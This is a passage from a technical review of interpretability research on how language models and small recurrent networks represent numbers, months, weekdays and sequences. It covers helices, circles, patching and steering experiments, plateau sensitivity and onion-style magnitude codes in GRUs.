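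A network may also arrange numbers around a circle in an unfamiliar order. Earlier researchers had described networks that multiply modulo a prime as using all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition, and found only a few frequencies in these networks.

### Numbers as several circles

Larger models trained on general text also have circles for ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden state of a number a as a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and its cosine and sine with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The pair with period 10 gives the last digit, and the pair with period 2 separates even from odd numbers. Because a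 also increases along a straight line, they call the shape a generalised helix.

To test the helix, researchers took a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the hidden state at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21. Copying in the actual hidden state raised it by 8.34, and using nine principal components raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition.

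Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention brings the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into token scores. However, they could not isolate the trigonometric step, and the sum's helix explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

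### Finding the sum inside a calendar question

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked in *Arithmetic in the Wild* whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its month circle or its ordinary addition to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They also tested weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums.

With offsets of up to twelve months, the model answered all 66 prompts correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only about two thirds of the 78 prompts that ran past December. A rotation would work the same way across December as across any other month, so these errors are a first hint that the model does something else. They don't settle the question, though, because Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 months right with the prompts and more lenient scoring of Engels and colleagues, and most of those prompts also run past December.

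For a more direct test, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method for locating a variable inside a hidden state. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If some subspace of the hidden state holds the input month, then copying that part from the second prompt into the first should turn the question into "two months after October". The answer should change from June to December. The search adjusts a subspace by gradient descent, without changing the model itself, until such swaps give the expected answers as often as possible. If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the new hidden state is

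h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where h₁ comes from the first prompt and h₂ from the second. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was. For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others.

The important step happens at the last token, in the feed-forward part of layer 18 of 32. Just before this step, swapping the input month worked in 93% of test pairs, and swapping the number of months worked in 97.5%. Just after it, the success rate for the input month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer worked in 85% of pairs. The answer also became available at this step for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

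These subspaces had up to eight dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and addition. The largest size tried usually worked best, so these figures don't show how many dimensions the model needs. A successful swap also doesn't show what the subspace encodes. The answer subspace for months could encode "February" or a number that the model later converts to February.

Feucht and colleagues patched between tasks, copying part of a hidden state from one kind of prompt into another. They had trained the subspaces on each task separately, so the training did not favour a match between tasks. When they copied the layer-18 state from "6 + 8 =" into a month prompt, they expected "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. Such patches produced the expected month about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40%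 for all three calendar and clock tasks.

In the opposite direction, copying the layer 18 state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt typically made the model answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers. If layer 18 held the month, they should have produced the same result. The patches gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, and they never made the model answer with a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra hundred appears because calendar questions never need a hundreds digit, so the copied state doesn't specify one.

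Patching also revealed the correct sum for 63% of the month prompts that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. In those cases, the model added correctly but made an error when converting the sum into a month.

### Periods of ten instead of twelve

Feucht and colleagues next trained probes to read the cosine and sine of the sum from plain addition prompts, for every period up to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not for 7 or 12, the number of days in a week and months in a year. When they applied the same probes to month and weekday prompts at layer 18, they again found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

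The difference from a month circle is easiest to see in the angles for three sums.

| Sum | Month | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | February | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° | 60° |
| 4 | April | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 120° |
| 14 | February | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 60° |

On a month circle, which has period 12, the sums 2 and 14 are the same point, February. On circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, 14 coincides with 4, because positions on these circles depend only on the last digit. The model therefore needs something else, such as a feature with period 20, to distinguish February from April.

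A small group of neurons does most of the addition. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 (about 0.2%) of the feed-forward neurons in layer 18, choosing ones whose output lies largely in the answer subspace for addition. They then switched off either these neurons or all the other feed-forward neurons in the layer.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
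| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods from 2 to 100, and each group writes to the Fourier feature with the same period. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2 shifts probability to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity. This suggests that the model keeps short periods because they separate neighbouring answers, much as the extra circles do in Nanda and colleagues' network, even though longer periods could in principle distinguish all the sums.

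Each neuron in Llama computes its output by multiplying two readings of the hidden state. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds mainly to the starting hour or month and the other to the offset. The Clock algorithm requires products like these, so this design may suit it. But Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons implement the exact trigonometric identities.

Feucht and colleagues also steered the model by setting the Fourier features at layer 18 to those of a chosen sum. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, setting it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, this worked for all four tasks, even though the probes were trained only on plain addition. But they had to make the features ten times their original strength. Results for individual prompts were also noisy, and steering largely failed for "three months after January". The Fourier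 features clearly affect the answer, but the steering doesn't show that they contain everything later layers use. The patching experiments are better evidence for the sum because they copy the model's own states at their normal strength.

Weekdays gave the least consistent results. Patching from weekday prompts into addition gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, except that weekdays lack a standard numbering. The two numberings would agree if the model treated the steered values 0 to 6 as 10 to 16, because counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10 and the next Monday 12. Steering for weekdays used only the periods 2, 5 and 10, so it set the last digit but not the tens digit. This would explain the mismatch, but nobody has tested it.

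### Whether the two studies conflict

Engels and colleagues changed the input day at its own token in early layers, before the model combined it with the offset. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token at layer 18, where the model combines them. The model can therefore represent the input day on a circle without adding the offset by rotating around that circle, just as someone can read 8 off a clock face and then add 6 on paper.

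Feucht and colleagues repeated the earlier study's circular probe and found that the day or month formed a circle at the input token across layers. At the last token, the answer didn't reliably form a circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition at layer 18. This matches the circle of answers that Engels and colleagues saw at layer 25 of Mistral. The late circle is therefore part of converting the sum into an answer.

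The probe found no earlier circle, but it could have missed a weak one at layer 18. It used only the five main principal components, and Engels and colleagues had to subtract other information before they could see their circle. The patching results don't depend on this probe, though, and they show that the state at layer 18 distinguishes sums that lead to the same month.

The model must also turn the month into a number. Month numbers alternate between odd and even, and no linear function of position on a flat circle of months can track this alternation. The best linear prediction is the same for every month. An attention head copies a linear function of a hidden state, so copying the flat circle to the last token would not supply this period-2 feature. Either a feed-forward layer must compute it, or the model must use the smaller ripples in other dimensions that a plot of the circle omits.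 Inserting an ideal flat circle in early layers changed the answers in Mistral and Llama 3, so later feed-forward layers can probably do the conversion.

The studies disagree about whether large models rotate days or months the way small networks rotate numbers. Feucht and colleagues found strong evidence against this in Llama-3.1-8B, but they did not test Mistral or work out how Llama converts 14 into February. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites their work as showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the computation. That is correct for the addition, but the circle still has a causal role in supplying the input.

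### The sum and the log-odds argument

"One month after January", "six months after August" and "sixteen months after October" are all February, although adding the month's number to the offset gives 2, 14 and 26. A model that answers all three with equal confidence gives the same log-odds between any two months in each case. By the log-odds identity, its last hidden states must then have the same component along the difference between any two months' unembeddings. These log-odds don't require the model to represent the sum, let alone along a single direction.

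The log-odds argument assumes that a feature is binary and that it appears as a contrast between the tokens the output compares. The sum meets neither condition, because in the month task it has 35 possible values, from 2 to 36, and it doesn't appear as a contrast between month tokens. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the sum, and the sum's multidimensional code doesn't contradict it.

The last token's hidden state at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B counts against the premise that intermediate layers inherit the output's geometry. If they did, that state would be organised by the answer month. It is instead organised by the sum, which the output doesn't need once the model has found the month.

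In defense of the extended argument, the output could plausibly influence layer 18 indirectly. "14" is itself a token that the model has to make more probable than other numbers after "6 + 8 =", and calendar questions may reuse the code the model developed for this purpose. But even for plain addition, the log-odds among many number tokens allow a code made of several circles. The output also can't explain why a calendar question should use that code, because nearly the same state at layer 18 leads to "14" in one prompt and "February" in the other.

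## Whether the weekday circle is continuous or seven separate states

The weekday ring could be continuous, with each angle standing for a different value, such as a time of the week, or it could be seven separate states arranged in a circle with nothing between them. In Engels and colleagues' experiment on Mistral, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday still produced a top-scoring day, but that doesn't show that the halfway point represents anything in the model.

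A continuous ring is one variable with two coordinates. One can also describe seven isolated states as seven directions from the centre, one per day, with only one active at a time. These directions are close to what Smith calls atoms.

A representation can sometimes be described both as a continuous curve and as a set of separate features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line to decide where to break it. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of its variance. Ten sparse features cover the same curve. About two are active at most counts, and mixtures of neighbouring features reproduce the counts between them. Ordinary text produces these in-between states, so they are a real part of the representation. The equivalent for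 weekdays would be text whose hidden states fall between two days.

### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the days usually cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. Their definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require continuity, but they thought continuity would strengthen the case that the circle represents time. They therefore ran Mistral 7B on phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 hidden states in the plane of the unmodified day names. "Very early" moved each day towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. They did not test whether these shifts affect the model's output.

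In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states with its output. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer 28 hidden states for each answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which also form a ring because most of the probability not given to the correct day goes to its neighbours. Distances between days along one curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the other.

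Wurgaft and colleagues next replaced the model's hidden state with points along the first curve. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved smoothly to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line between the same endpoints, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The outputs along the curve also stayed closer to those the model produces without interference. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, searching for hidden states that would make the output follow its own ring. The path they found resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line.

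This is good evidence that steering works better along the curve than along a straight line, but much weaker evidence that the model itself uses the points between days. Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the study's code, describes the outputs as seven clusters with a fitted path through them. The correlation of 0.99 compares distances between the seven days, so it doesn't test whether the points in between mean anything.

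### Why steering near the output is smooth

Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the softmax alone could produce much of this smoothness. By the log-odds identity, the log-odds between any two tokens change at a constant rate as the last hidden state moves along a straight line.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) report in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that, halfway along such a line, tokens plausible at both ends gain probability and tokens plausible at only one end lose it. For example, words such as "the" become more probable between a context that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin". This may be why unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than the days in the middle of Wurgaft and colleagues' straight paths.

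Suppose the seven days have one-hot unembeddings, so that every pair of days is equally far apart, and each day has a hidden state of length 4.6 along its own coordinate. If we join these states with straight segments in calendar order, the log-odds of Monday over Tuesday fall steadily from 4.6 to −4.6 along the first segment, and the log-odds of Tuesday over Wednesday do the same along the second. The prediction changes smoothly and in the right order, even though the states form a regular simplex and the order comes entirely from how we joined them.

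In this example, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would skip the days between, as Wurgaft and colleagues observed. On a flat heptagon, the same line would make Tuesday and then Wednesday the most probable day. The jumps therefore suggest that the days spread into more than two dimensions, although the layers after layer 28 could also contribute. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, as a related limitation, that the answers in their tasks are the concept's own values, so the output displays the concept's structure directly.

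### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues instead changed the hidden state early in the network, so that later layers could process the change. Their test relies on activation plateaus, regions in which small changes to a hidden state have little effect on the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found such regions by moving hidden states gradually from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed within a region but changed sharply at its boundary. Untrained networks had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size.

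If the model has seven separate weekday states, each should lie in its own plateau, with high sensitivity between plateaus. Gupta and colleagues fitted a ring through the average hidden states for the days at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues. They then moved the weekday token's hidden state around the ring in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and measured the effect at the final full stop.

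They chose these sentences because a question about weekdays could force the output into seven categories. Weekday names get about 74% of the next-token probability after Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, but only about 2% after these sentences.

The response to equal moves around the ring was step-like, with the output changing little near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. With steering at layer 2, the difference between the days and the gaps grew at successively later layers, so the steps develop inside the network and not only in the softmax.

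Gupta and colleagues also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how layer 28 changes in response to a tiny change at layer 2. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures sensitivity in all directions at once. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

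| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect along the ring is large in two of the three models, but the overall minima are shallow in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL. A network that only sorted positions on the ring into seven sectors would also be more sensitive along the ring near the borders. It wouldn't need to be more sensitive to random changes there, so the small effect in random directions is better evidence that the gaps lie outside the model's usual activations.

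The seven weekday names in the vocabulary amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it. Their scores change a lot around the ring even when their probabilities are tiny. When Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output (each name with and without a leading space) by setting their scores to minus infinity, the changes in the output became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Tokens unrelated to weekdays showed the sevenfold pattern most strongly, and their unembeddings were no closer to those of the weekday names than a random token's.

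Gupta and colleagues also repeated the test on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. The response changed in steps when they moved the input day at layer 2, but smoothly when they moved the hidden state at the answer position at layer 28. They attribute the difference to the number of layers left to process the change. But the interventions also target different days, the one in the question and the one in the answer. Steering the input day stopped working by layer 22, and steering the answer only began to work around layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues located the addition. So the input ring could be stepped and the answer ring smooth.

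Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody knows what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies states that the model normally produces. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that sensitivity also depends on the direction of a change. Models responded more to a change along one concept's direction, such as gender or wealth, than to an equally large change along a mixture of two. Their fitted formula implies that a typical even mixture had to be about 5% larger to have the same effect. They suggest that networks correct small errors but not changes to their own features. High sensitivity between Monday and Tuesday could therefore partly reflect a change along one of the model's feature directions.

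But whatever causes the plateaus, the steps are hard to reconcile with a ring on which every angle matters. If later layers used the angle as a continuous quantity, a 10° shift near Monday should have about as much effect as the same shift halfway to Tuesday.

### Looking for something between the days

Time of day is the most natural candidate for what fills the gaps between weekdays. If it were spread evenly around the circle, each day would cover about 51°, with its start and end about 26° on either side of its midpoint. Gupta and colleagues tested 22 clock times in sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday." The clock times shifted the position on the circle in the direction that Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation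 between clock times (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

To test whether the small shifts matter, they used prompts that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the model's average predicted hour. Moving the weekday up to halfway towards a neighbour changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. If the halfway point meant midnight, it should have changed by many hours. They then took the difference between the hidden states for "late" and "early", removed the part along the ring, and shifted the hidden state by the same amount along what remained. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction of the shift. The model evidently represents the time of day, but mostly in directions other than the one around the ring.

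A point between two days could also represent doubt about which is correct. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that gave two days varying weight, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They recorded the layer 28 hidden state at each sentence's full stop. As the sentence became more evenly balanced, the hidden state moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. At an even split, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence committed to one day, while its angle from the nearest spoke was almost unchanged. The average over many balanced sentences could still fall between the days, but only because some hidden states were near one spoke and some near the other.

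The pattern also held for five other ways of expressing doubt, such as percentages and odds, but when the days were neighbours, the two groups overlapped too much to separate cleanly. The radius can show how uncertain the model is, but not which other day is possible, because a shortened Monday vector looks the same whether the alternative is Wednesday or Thursday. That information must be in other dimensions or at the positions of the two day names.

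Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for hidden states that fall between days in 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. At first the seven groups overlapped heavily, because the typical scatter within a day was 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven hidden states. The subtraction removes any shift that the context causes equally for all days, but would leave a rotation in place. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the hidden states formed seven separate clusters.

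Context therefore mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it, as we'd expect if the network adds the weekday's vector to vectors for everything else. But every excerpt ended with the name of a day, so seven clusters were likely from the start. The experiment didn't test texts that refer to a time between two days without naming either.

### Concepts with real values in between

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Neither Wurgaft and colleagues nor Engels and colleagues seem to have published a reply yet, although Engels and Michaud commented on a draft.

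Work on colour gives a partial answer. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, showed images in 100 evenly spaced hues to models that take images and text. The vectors that the vision part passes to the language model formed a closed curve. The points between red and orange on this curve come from actual inputs instead of a fitted line. But the points were unevenly spaced, with hues that people call "green" bunched together. So a representation can be continuous and still partly follow the categories of language.

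They also changed the colour the models reported, with success rates of 85% to 96% in three models. Those changes were between six named colours, so they don't show whether the models use the hues in between.

The evidence from colour words is less clear. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared models' hidden states for colour descriptions with a standard map of how people perceive colour. The match was weak, mostly between 0 and 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1. It peaked in the early to middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. The paper includes no experiments that steer models between colours.

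The best evidence that models use curves along their length comes from numerical concepts. Gurnee and colleagues changed where Claude broke the line by replacing the hidden state for one character count with the average for another. Modell's steering along the curve of release years is similar evidence. Neither study measured whether sensitivity is even along the curve. Repeating Gupta and colleagues' test on character counts or hues would show whether the seven minima they found are specific to weekdays or whether continuous concepts also have plateaus.

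### Seven states and the log-odds argument

Weekdays don't form a single direction whether they are represented as seven separate states around a circle or as a continuous ring, and the premise that the concept is binary fails in both cases.

One could try to restore the premise by treating each day as its own yes-or-no concept, such as Monday or not Monday. But the log-odds identity compares one token with one other token. Among the seven days, the log-odds of Monday against all the rest are

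f(x)·g(Monday) − log Σ exp(f(x)·g(k)),

where the sum runs over the other six days. The second term is generally not a linear function of the hidden state, so the identity doesn't give "Monday or not" a single direction either.

The identity also applies to every point on a ring at the last layer, including points that no text produces, so it can't determine whether the gaps between days are empty. The predictions the model has to make can determine this, at least for the last hidden state. If Sunday and Monday are equally likely, as in the midnight diary entry, the last hidden state must have a dot product of zero with g(Sunday) − g(Monday), assuming no biases, so it lies exactly between the two days along that direction. Gupta and colleagues looked for intermediate states where the text had already named a day, rather than where the model was about to predict one and more than one was plausible.

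## Storing a sequence by magnitude in recurrent networks

On the weekday circle, a point's angle alone determines the day. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks in which the length of a token's vector marks the token's position in a sequence. The paper calls this an onion representation, since the network reads the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time. Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample to the strong claim that networks represent every feature as a direction.

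The recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a single hidden state at each step. A transformer can access its hidden states for earlier tokens, but a recurrent network has to store all the information it will use later in one vector of fixed size.

### Gates and the repeat task

Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs). At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector u from the current token and the previous state. It also computes a gate z, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. The new state is

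h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate near 1 overwrites an entry, and a gate near 0 leaves it alone. (A second gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.)

In the repeat task, the network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, followed by a marker, and then has to output the same tokens in order. During the output phase, each output becomes the next input. The state at the end of the input therefore has to contain the whole sequence. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units (entries in the state) on a million sequences. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and wider networks repeated practically all of them.

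Gates can encode a token's position as the magnitude of its weight in the state. Suppose the candidate state depends only on the current token. Each token then enters the state with a weight equal to its gate value z, and every later step multiplies that weight by 1 − z, using the later step's gate value. If the gates stay at 0.5, three tokens end up with weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the latest is the strongest. If the gates fall from 1 to 0.29 to 0.10, the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, so the first token is the strongest and each later one has about 0.4 times the weight of the one before.

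In a 64-unit network, the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested the onion hypothesis to Csordás and colleagues. In a 1,024-unit network, each gate closed sharply at its own point in the sequence, so the network stored different positions in different entries of the state.

### A memory in a single number

The smallest onion is a single number that stores three values, each of them +1 or −1:

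h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃.

Sorting the eight possible values of h gives this table:

| h | −1.56 | −1.24 | −0.76 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| x₂ | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| x₃ | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | + |

The sign of h always gives x₁. The best single threshold gets x₂ right in six of the eight cases and x₃ right in only five, one more than guessing would.

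Subtracting each term once its sign is known solves the problem. If h is 0.76, it is positive, so x₁ is +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, which is negative, so x₂ is −1. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so x₃ is +1. This works for sequences of any length if the factor is below one half, because all the later terms together are then smaller than the current one. Csordás and colleagues built a version that uses vectors instead of single numbers, also with a factor of 0.4, and it learned the repeat task perfectly.

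Rounding limits the number of layers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, but the seventh term of the sum is 0.0041. The trained GRUs still stored nine positions in this format, possibly because many entries of the state hold redundant copies.

The memory h is a sum of parts that cannot be read out linearly. The best linear function of h accounts for 84% of the variance of x₁, 13% of that of x₂ and 2% of that of x₃. Even for x₁, a linear function can only separate the values with a threshold, because any linear estimate of the value itself is off by at least 0.56 in some cases. Garg and colleagues describe this difference between representing features linearly and accessing them linearly.

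If the code remains a pure magnitude code, adding dimensions doesn't let a linear probe detect a token in second place without responding more strongly to the same token in first place. If e is the vector for the token "c", then "c" in first place adds e to the state and "c" in second place adds 0.4e. A linear probe that outputs 1 for "c" in second place must therefore output 2.5 for "c" in first place.

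### Three hypotheses about the trained networks

Csordás and colleagues first expected the network to store each position in a separate linear subspace. They tested this with a variant of distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues later applied to calendar questions. The variant learns a rotation of the state and which rotated coordinates belong to each position. For example, copying positions 1 and 3 from the state for "b 4 a 1" into the state for "x d y c" should make the network output "b d a c".

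When this failed for all but the widest networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams). Pairs are useful because the network receives its own output. After producing "d", it can find the stored pair that begins with "d" and output the second member. The next token is ambiguous when a token occurs twice, so pairs can't be the whole mechanism.

For the onion hypothesis, they replaced one token with another by adding a vector to the state:

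h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), where s_j = gγ^j + βj + b.

Here E holds a learned vector for each symbol, j is the position, and g, γ, β and b are learned vectors that set the scale for each entry of the state. The table gives the accuracy of the three interventions.

| Units | Position subspaces | Bigram subspaces | Onion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
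| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

As a control, they fixed γ and β at 1, so the edit could not learn how the scale changes with position, and accuracy was only 21%.

The search can find subspaces in networks as small as 64 units when the subspaces exist. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that received blank inputs during the output phase instead of their own outputs. Bigram swaps worked 95% of the time in the 64-unit versions of these networks.

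### Decoding without feedback

Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the final state. The table shows the results for 64 units.

| Probe | GRU trained with feedback | GRU trained without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU that doesn't receive its own outputs | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU that does | 0.98 | 1.00 |
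| Onion probe, which subtracts each token before reading the next | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In the networks trained with feedback, only the probes that also use feedback work. This shows that decoders of ordinary size don't learn to decode an onion without feedback. Csordás and colleagues conclude that doing so is impossible, which is too strong. In the one-number memory, the formula sign(h − sign(h)) gives x₂ directly from h, and a large enough feed-forward network could compute the equivalent for longer sequences. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a linear probe can score low even when a nonlinear decoder recovers the feature accurately.

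The last column shows that without feedback, 64 units were enough for a memory that a linear probe could mostly read, and these networks repeated essentially every sequence correctly. So a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the onion by itself. To form it, the networks also needed a way to remove each token after producing it, which feedback provides.

### Magnitude as position

Olah's second criterion for a linear representation is that scaling a feature's vector changes only the feature's intensity. In an onion representation, multiplying a token's vector by 0.4 moves the token back one place in the sequence without making it any less present. In Llama, by contrast, a shorter weekday vector went with less certainty about the day but still represented the same day.

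The criterion could still work if one chose a different feature. Suppose each of the 30 symbols has its own perpendicular direction, which is easily possible in 64 dimensions. The state's coordinate along the direction for "c" is then 1 if "c" is due first, 0.4 if it is due second, and so on. On this interpretation, the magnitude is the intensity of a feature, how soon "c" is due, and a linear function can read it. Psychologists have a similar model of human memory for sequences, the primacy gradient, in which earlier items have stronger activations. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) point out in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* that the onion is a code of this kind.

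This interpretation fails when tokens repeat. If "c" is due second and third, its coordinate is 0.56, which as an intensity would mean that "c" is due once, somewhere between first and second. The network has to decode 0.56 as two positions instead, so the coordinate isn't an intensity. Repeats occur in about 74% of random nine-token sequences drawn from 30 symbols.

### What the softmax requires of the memory

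The GRU applies its softmax to the state without normalising it first, so the log-odds identity holds exactly, apart from a bias for each token. In the one-number memory, suppose the log-odds of + over − for the next output are 10h. When x₁ is +1, they range from 4.4 to 15.6, so the correct output has a probability of at least 98.8%. The log-odds of x₁ vary with x₂ and x₃, which violates the constancy premise, but a single direction still determines the next token, so the onion matches the log-odds argument's prediction for that token.

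The network predicts x₂ one step later, after it has received x₁ as input and subtracted it. The log-odds of x₂ are then a linear function of the new state, 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃. In terms of the old state h, they are proportional to h − x₁, which is linear in h as long as x₁ is a separate input. But x₁ is the sign of h, so as a function of h alone, the log-odds of x₂ jump when h crosses zero.

At the first step, the token premise fails for x₂ because its value doesn't appear as a contrast between possible next tokens. The softmax therefore doesn't determine whether the network stores x₂ in its own subspace, as the 1,024-unit GRUs do, or at a smaller magnitude in the same subspace as x₁. The output constrains x₂ at a later step, but only through an update that can subtract anything obscuring it.

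The identity also implies that later tokens are harder to decode with confidence. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a magnitude of 0.00066. After the first eight are removed, the remaining state would have to be multiplied by about 7,000 to give the correct symbol odds of 100 to 1 over its opposite. A trained network would have to use very long unembedding vectors, enlarge the remainder at each step, or make the scale fall more slowly.

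### Why the onion edit works in wide networks

In networks with 1,024 units, the onion edit succeeds 94% of the time, even though position subspaces explain these networks perfectly. So a successful onion edit alone doesn't show that a network has an onion. The edit adds a vector that depends on the position and the two symbols, which can work in any network whose state is roughly a sum of one contribution per position, including networks with separate subspaces. In the small networks, the success of the edit together with the failure of every subspace swap identifies the onion.

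Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit imitates the wide networks' sharp gates by combining many entries with different rates of decay. A small example shows how different rates can turn a magnitude code into a linear one. Store the same three values in three numbers, with factors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

- h₁ = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃
- h₂ = x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.36x₃
- h₃ = x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.64x₃

Now h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ equals 0.08x₃, so multiplying it by 12.5 gives x₃ exactly, and similar sums give x₁ and x₂. All three values can be read linearly even though each number on its own is an onion. This readout is sensitive to noise because the large coefficients also multiply rounding errors. The onion and the linear memory are therefore two ends of a range. The scale vector s_j, with a separate rate for each entry, covers a good part of that range. When the rates differ, a token's direction also changes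 with position, so the 87% at 64 units doesn't show that magnitude alone is enough.

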